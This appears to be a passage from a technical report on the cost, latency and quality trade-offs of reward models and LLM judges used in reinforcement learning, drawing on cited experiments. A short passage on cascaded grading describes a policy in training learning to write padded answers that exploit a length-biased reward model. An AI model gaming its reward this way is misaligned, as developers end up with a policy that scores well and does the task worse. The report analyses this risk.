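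| Grading method | Judgments | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One score per answer, low effort | 1,024,000 | 44 million |
| One score per answer, medium effort | 1,024,000 | 205 million |
| One score per answer, high effort | 1,024,000 | 1.0 billion |
| All pairs, high effort | 3,584,000 | 3.5 billion |
| All pairs in both orders, high effort | 7,168,000 | 7.0 billion |

Comparing every pair among eight rollouts takes 28 judgments instead of eight, so $J$ is 3.5. For $G$ rollouts, $J$ is $(G-1)/2$, so it rises to 7.5 with 16 rollouts.

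These totals leave out the text the judge reads. If the instructions, the request and the answer come to 1,000 tokens, the judge in the example run reads about 1 billion tokens at any level of effort. High effort then multiplies the written tokens by 23 but the total by only about two. Written tokens take more time, because a model produces them one after another but can read a whole prompt in parallel. High effort therefore multiplies the true cost by between two and 23.

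Rubrics raise $J$ when the judge checks each criterion in a separate call. *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents RuscaRL, which shows the policy part of the rubric early in training and gradually withdraws it. Its medical rubrics had 11.5 criteria on average, so a step with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt took 5,888 calls. Five passes through the 4,500 prompts come to about 350 steps and 2 million calls. The judge would have to process each answer 11 or 12 times, but its prompt puts the conversation before the criterion, so a server can cache the processed conversation and reuse it for each criterion.

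### Hardware for a reasoning judge

Liu and colleagues trained each policy on four machines with eight A100 processors (GPUs) each, and reserved another four such machines for the reasoning judge. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours. Each run therefore used about 7,680 GPU-hours, half of them for grading, which would cost about $15,000 at an illustrative price of $2 per GPU-hour.

Training the judge to imitate the reference judge's reasoning took eight GPUs for 20 to 30 hours, and the reinforcement learning that followed took 32 GPUs for 20 to 40 hours. This adds 800 to 1,520 GPU-hours, or 10% to 20% of one policy run, but a developer can reuse the judge for later policies. Because of cost, the experiment included no reasoning judge with more than 8 billion parameters.

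Pairwise judging made training take roughly six times as long on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues did not try it on a larger scale. The number of judgments rose 3.5-fold, which would not by itself explain the slowdown. Each judgment also covers two answers instead of one, and judging both orders would double the number of calls.

*RRC* proposes reducing the number of calls needed to rank answers by comparing each rollout with a fixed set of reference answers, called anchors. With $m$ rollouts and $n$ anchors, this takes $mn$ calls, while comparing all pairs takes $m(m-1)/2$, so anchors save calls only if $n$ is smaller than $(m-1)/2$. With eight anchors, 8 rollouts need 64 calls, compared with 28 for all pairs, and 64 rollouts need 512, compared with 2,016.

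The same experiments show roughly how much extra calls help. With the larger reward model and a policy that reasons before answering, the AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 35.8% with the usual one comparison per rollout to 38.7% with every pair of rollouts compared. For eight rollouts, comparing every pair takes 3.5 times as many calls. Repeating each comparison eight times and taking the majority raised the score only to 40.0%. Across all the settings tested, eight votes changed the score by between −0.4 and +2.1 points. Gains this small would be expected if most of the remaining error is bias rather than noise.

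### The price of human labels

The cost of a human label is the annotator's time multiplied by their wage, and both vary widely. Readers in the study by Wen and colleagues had three minutes per answer, which costs $1 at an illustrative wage of $20 an hour. The business experts in *EuroExec* spent about five hours on six answers, or roughly $80 per answer at $100 an hour.

At five minutes per answer and $20 an hour, grading the example run by hand would take about 85,000 hours and cost $1.7 million. Collecting 40,500 comparisons, the size of the dataset *RRC* used, would cost about $68,000 at the same rate. The developer pays for those comparisons only once, which is the main economic argument for a reward model. The saving shrinks if the policy's answers drift so far from the labelled ones that the developer has to buy new labels.

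Labels from a language model are far cheaper. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) paid about $2.43 for GPT-4o to check 500 answers against 3,766 criteria, or half a cent per answer. At that rate, grading the whole example run would cost about $5,000. The human estimate is more than 300 times as high, and would still be about 70 times as high if people needed only one minute per answer.

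### Latency and throughput

Reasoning also makes each verdict slower. *Think Twice* (Jiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) timed several reward models on two H100 GPUs. The models listed as "scalar" produce only a score. The paper's own BR-RM models reason twice, first choosing the few aspects of the answers that matter most, such as factual accuracy or safety, and then rereading the answers with those in mind. Accuracy is the average over three benchmarks of fixed answer pairs.

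| Reward model | Type | Seconds per case | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | scalar | 0.015 | 73.9 |
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | scalar | 0.25 | 78.8 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-7B | reasoning | 5.1 | 73.9 |
| RM-R1-Qwen-Instruct-32B | reasoning | 10.3 | 81.2 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-8B | reasoning, two passes | 9.5 | 82.6 |
| BR-RM-Qwen-14B | reasoning, two passes | 15.9 | 84.2 |

(The paper's timing comparison lists 72.3% for InternLM2, but its three benchmark scores average 73.9%.)

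Reasoning did not always justify the extra time it took. The 7-billion-parameter reasoning model took 340 times as long as the scalar model of the same size and was no more accurate. The best reasoning model beat the best scalar model in the table by 5.4 points but took 64 times as long. Accuracy on all three benchmarks peaked at two passes and fell with three or four.

Latency is the time a single verdict takes, and throughput is the number of verdicts completed per second. Throughput determines most of the cost of grading, because a server works on many requests at once. At a latency of 9.5 seconds, a million verdicts would take almost four months if they ran one after another. The grader in the RuscaRL experiments completed about 98 calls per second on eight GPUs, although each call required a written explanation and so must have taken much longer than a hundredth of a second. Latency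 matters mainly for the last answers in each step.

### When grading delays training

If the three stages of a training step (writing, grading and updating) run one after another, the step takes

$$T_{\text{sequence}} = T_{\text{rollout}} + T_{\text{reward}} + T_{\text{update}}$$

In the RuscaRL experiments, each training step took 115 seconds, of which grading took 60 and the other two stages took 40 and 15. The policy had 7 billion parameters and the grader, Qwen3-32B, had 32 billion. Zhou and colleagues conclude that rubric rewards roughly double training time, which matches these figures, since a step would take 55 seconds if grading were instantaneous.

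They also point out that the judge can start on the first finished answers while the policy is still writing others. The step then takes

$$T_{\text{overlap}} = \max(T_{\text{rollout}}, T_{\text{reward}}) + T_{\text{update}}$$

With the same figures, this is 75 seconds. Grading takes 20 seconds longer than writing, so it still delays the update by that much. If grading took less than 40 seconds, it would not lengthen the step.

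Waiting time differs from total computation. The policy and the grader each ran on their own machine with eight H200 GPUs, and when they ran sequentially, each machine sat idle while the other worked. The table counts the machine time a developer has to reserve per step, including idle time. The third row is calculated from the formula, and the fourth assumes a second grading machine would halve the grading time.

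| Arrangement | Seconds per step | Machine-seconds reserved |
|---|---|---|
| No grading time and no grading machine | 55 | 55 |
| Stages in sequence | 115 | 230 |
| Grading overlaps with writing | 75 | 150 |
| Overlap, with two grading machines | 55 | 165 |

Rubric grading therefore doubles the length of a step and quadruples the reserved machine time, unless other jobs can use the idle machines. Overlapping the stages reduces both by about a third. Adding a second grading machine then shortens the step by more than a quarter but uses 10% more machine time, which is worthwhile for a developer who needs faster steps.

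The overlap formula describes the best case. The judge can't start until the policy has finished at least one answer, and it still has to grade the last answer after the policy finishes generating. If the longest answer arrives after 40 seconds and takes 10 seconds to grade, the update can't start until 50 seconds have passed, however many machines are grading.

Jiao and colleagues argue that modern asynchronous training, which separates grading from policy updates, keeps a slow reward model from blocking the run. Training no longer waits for the last grade, but the judge must still keep up with the policy. If the policy writes 12 answers per second and the judge grades 10, the backlog grows by 7,200 answers an hour. The policy may have changed a good deal by the time the algorithm uses a grade from that backlog.

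### A faster grader and a worse policy

Zhou and colleagues also tried a faster grader, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses only about a tenth of its 30 billion parameters for each token. Grading time fell from 60 seconds per step to 18, short enough for overlap to keep it from lengthening the step. The policy's score on HealthBench-500, a subset of 500 HealthBench conversations, fell from 56.4 to 48.9. They describe the loss in quality as slight, but the starting policy had scored 23.4, so nearly a quarter of the improvement was lost with the faster grader.

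The next table compares five graders used to train the same policy. Agreement with human experts is measured by Cohen's κ on 940 criteria. GPT-4.1 graded both medical benchmarks.

| Grader | Agreement with experts | HealthBench-500 | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.58 | 45.3 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 0.74 | 48.9 | 60.9 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.74 | 56.6 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76 | 56.4 | 65.3 |
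| Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct | 0.80 | 56.6 | 65.8 |

The faster grader matched gpt-oss-120b in agreement with experts but trained a policy that scored 7.7 points lower on HealthBench-500, so a developer could not have detected the problem from expert agreement alone. The grader with 235 billion parameters agreed with experts most often but produced almost the same policy as Qwen3-32B. Paying for a grader larger than Qwen3-32B would have improved the policy very little on this task.

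Checking fewer criteria also reduces judge calls. When Zhou and colleagues permanently removed a random half of each rubric, which would halve the number of calls, the HealthBench-500 score fell from 52.0 to 43.2 with ordinary rubric training and from 56.4 to 48.1 with RuscaRL. *Rubric Dropout* instead ignores a different random subset at each step, so no criterion is permanently excluded. A judge that checks criteria one at a time could skip the ignored ones and avoid up to half of its calls, probably with a smaller drop in score than permanent removal causes.

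### Reading a verdict from a small model

A judge doesn't have to write anything. Xie and colleagues gave the 1.7-billion-parameter model Qwen3-1.7B a prompt, an answer and one criterion, and took the vector of internal activations $h$ at the last token. A probe, like the one Mukherjee and Sitaram trained, turns this vector into the probability that the answer meets the criterion:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

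Training the probe adjusts only its weights $w$ and constant $b$, and leaves the language model unchanged. A set of 3,766 GPT-4o labels, which cost $2.43, was enough to train the probe used for reinforcement learning. The reward for an answer is the weighted average of the probabilities for its criteria.

Each of five judges supplied the reward for training a 4-billion-parameter policy on science questions. The first column of scores gives each type of judge's macro-F1, the average of its F1 scores for met and unmet criteria, on fixed answers. Both score columns use GPT-4o's verdicts as the standard.

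| Judge | Macro-F1 on fixed answers | Policy's rubric score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| Qwen3-8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

The policy started at 0.232 and reached its highest score with the 1.7-billion-parameter probe. That probe used 2.33 hours of judging time, while the 8-billion-parameter judge, which wrote out its verdicts, used 24.98 hours, 10.7 times as long. The whole run became only 1.26 times as fast, taking 8 hours 52 minutes instead of 11 hours 12 minutes, because many judge calls had run in parallel and the rest of the training took as long as before. Making the probe faster would save at most another 2.33 hours.

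The probe that was most accurate on fixed answers trained the worst policy. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes gave many rollouts nearly the same extreme score, which left GRPO with few differences to learn from. These probes resemble the accurate but compressed reward model in the experiments by Razin and colleagues. A developer therefore can't choose a probe by its test accuracy and has to try several in training, which uses up some of the savings.

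The claim that the small probe trained a better policy than the 8-billion-parameter judge needs caution, because the probe learned to imitate GPT-4o, and GPT-4o then graded the policies. Any errors the two share would raise the probe's result. The judge was not trained to imitate GPT-4o and was fairly inaccurate on fixed answers. Independent evidence does indicate that the probe's policy improved on its starting point. In blind comparisons, members of the research team preferred the trained policy 72 times out of 100, and its accuracy on the multiple-choice test GPQA-Diamond rose from 33.5% to 38.8%. Neither check compared it with the policy trained on the judge's written verdicts.

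A probe's performance also depends on the kind of answers it was trained on. The macro-F1 of the 1.7-billion-parameter probe fell from 0.835 to 0.741 on answers from two other model families. A probe trained on science rubrics scored 0.718 on medical ones, compared with 0.782 for a probe trained on medicine. New labels cost very little when a language model supplies them, so refitting the probe during a run would be affordable. Having people check those labels would add much more to the cost.

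### Compressed reasoning

Yuan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging in Latent Space*, keep the judge's step-by-step reasoning but shorten it. Their judge, LatentGRM, reasons in vectors instead of words. Each vector is a weighted mixture of the model's internal representations of words and replaces about eight tokens of a written assessment. The judge first learns to compress written assessments into these vectors, then learns to generate them itself and give a verdict.

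At 8 billion parameters, the judge's reasoning was about nine times shorter than that of a judge trained on the same data to write out its assessments. Judging time fell by a factor of 6.1 to 7.0 when both judges took the majority of five votes. Time probably fell less than length because the judge still has to read the request, the rubric and both answers. If nearly 1,000 tokens of reasoning could also shrink by a factor of nine, the example run would need about 110 million reasoning steps instead of 1 billion.

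The compressed judge, LatentGRM, averaged 69.0% accuracy on eight sets of fixed answer pairs, compared with 68.1% for the judge that wrote its assessments. Much of that lead came from one set, where LatentGRM scored 6.4 points higher. On another set it scored 1.9 points lower. Because the answers were fixed, these tests don't show how well a policy would learn from LatentGRM.

The developer also can no longer read the judge's reasons directly. A separate model can turn the vectors back into text, but the reconstruction may not match what determined the verdict. Lai and colleagues found unsound reasons behind many correct verdicts by reading what judges had written. The same check on a compressed judge would be slower and less certain.

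### Making fewer judgments

Another way to cut costs is to check only the fault an answer is most likely to have. A critic reads the answer and names one suspected fault, and a judge or a tool verifies it. With 11.5 criteria per rubric, this takes two calls instead of 11 or 12. The developer could spend part of the saving on a more reliable check. For example, if the critic suspects that the dose in a medical answer is too high, the verifier can look it up in a table.

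In return, the reward is less informative. An answer with one fault and an answer with five both fail, and if every rollout for a prompt fails, GRPO gets no learning signal from that prompt. A faulty answer also passes whenever the critic flags something that isn't a fault. The critic therefore has to be trained to keep up with the policy, for instance by rewarding it whenever the verifier confirms a fault it flagged, and this training takes additional compute.

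A developer can also use a cheap reward model for most answers and call a strong judge only when the cheap model is uncertain. If the cheap model costs $c_{\text{cheap}}$ per case, the strong judge costs $c_{\text{strong}}$, and a share $q$ of cases goes to the strong judge, the average cost is

$$c = c_{\text{cheap}} + q\, c_{\text{strong}}$$

The 70-billion-parameter scalar model takes 0.25 seconds, and the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model takes 10.3 seconds. If the reasoning model runs only when the scalar model is uncertain, and this happens in 20% of cases ($q$), the average time is 2.3 seconds, 78% less than using the reasoning model every time. A small score difference between two answers is one simple sign of uncertainty.

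This works well if the reward model's mistakes are mostly on pairs it scores closely, but it doesn't catch confident mistakes. A reward model that strongly favours long answers will give a padded answer a large lead, so the pair never reaches the strong judge. A policy in training can learn to write such answers. Sending a small random sample of confident cases to the strong judge would show how often this happens. At 2% of cases, it would add about 0.2 seconds to the average time.

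The policy can also judge its own answers, as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 do. The developer then doesn't have to host a second model or train a separate preference model, and the judge improves if the policy learns to judge along with answering. But a policy that writes 982 tokens of reasoning about each answer still has to produce 1 billion tokens in the example run, the same number as a separate judge. If the policy is larger than the judge it replaces, grading takes more compute.

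One of the five graders in the RuscaRL experiments, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was the same model as the starting policy. This is close to self-judging, except that the grader stayed fixed while the policy learned. The trained policy scored 45.3 on HealthBench-500, compared with 56.4 when Qwen3-32B was the grader, so a grader with less than a quarter of the parameters produced about two thirds of the improvement. A policy that also trains as a judge might do better, but gaps in its knowledge and a preference for its own style could still distort its judgments.
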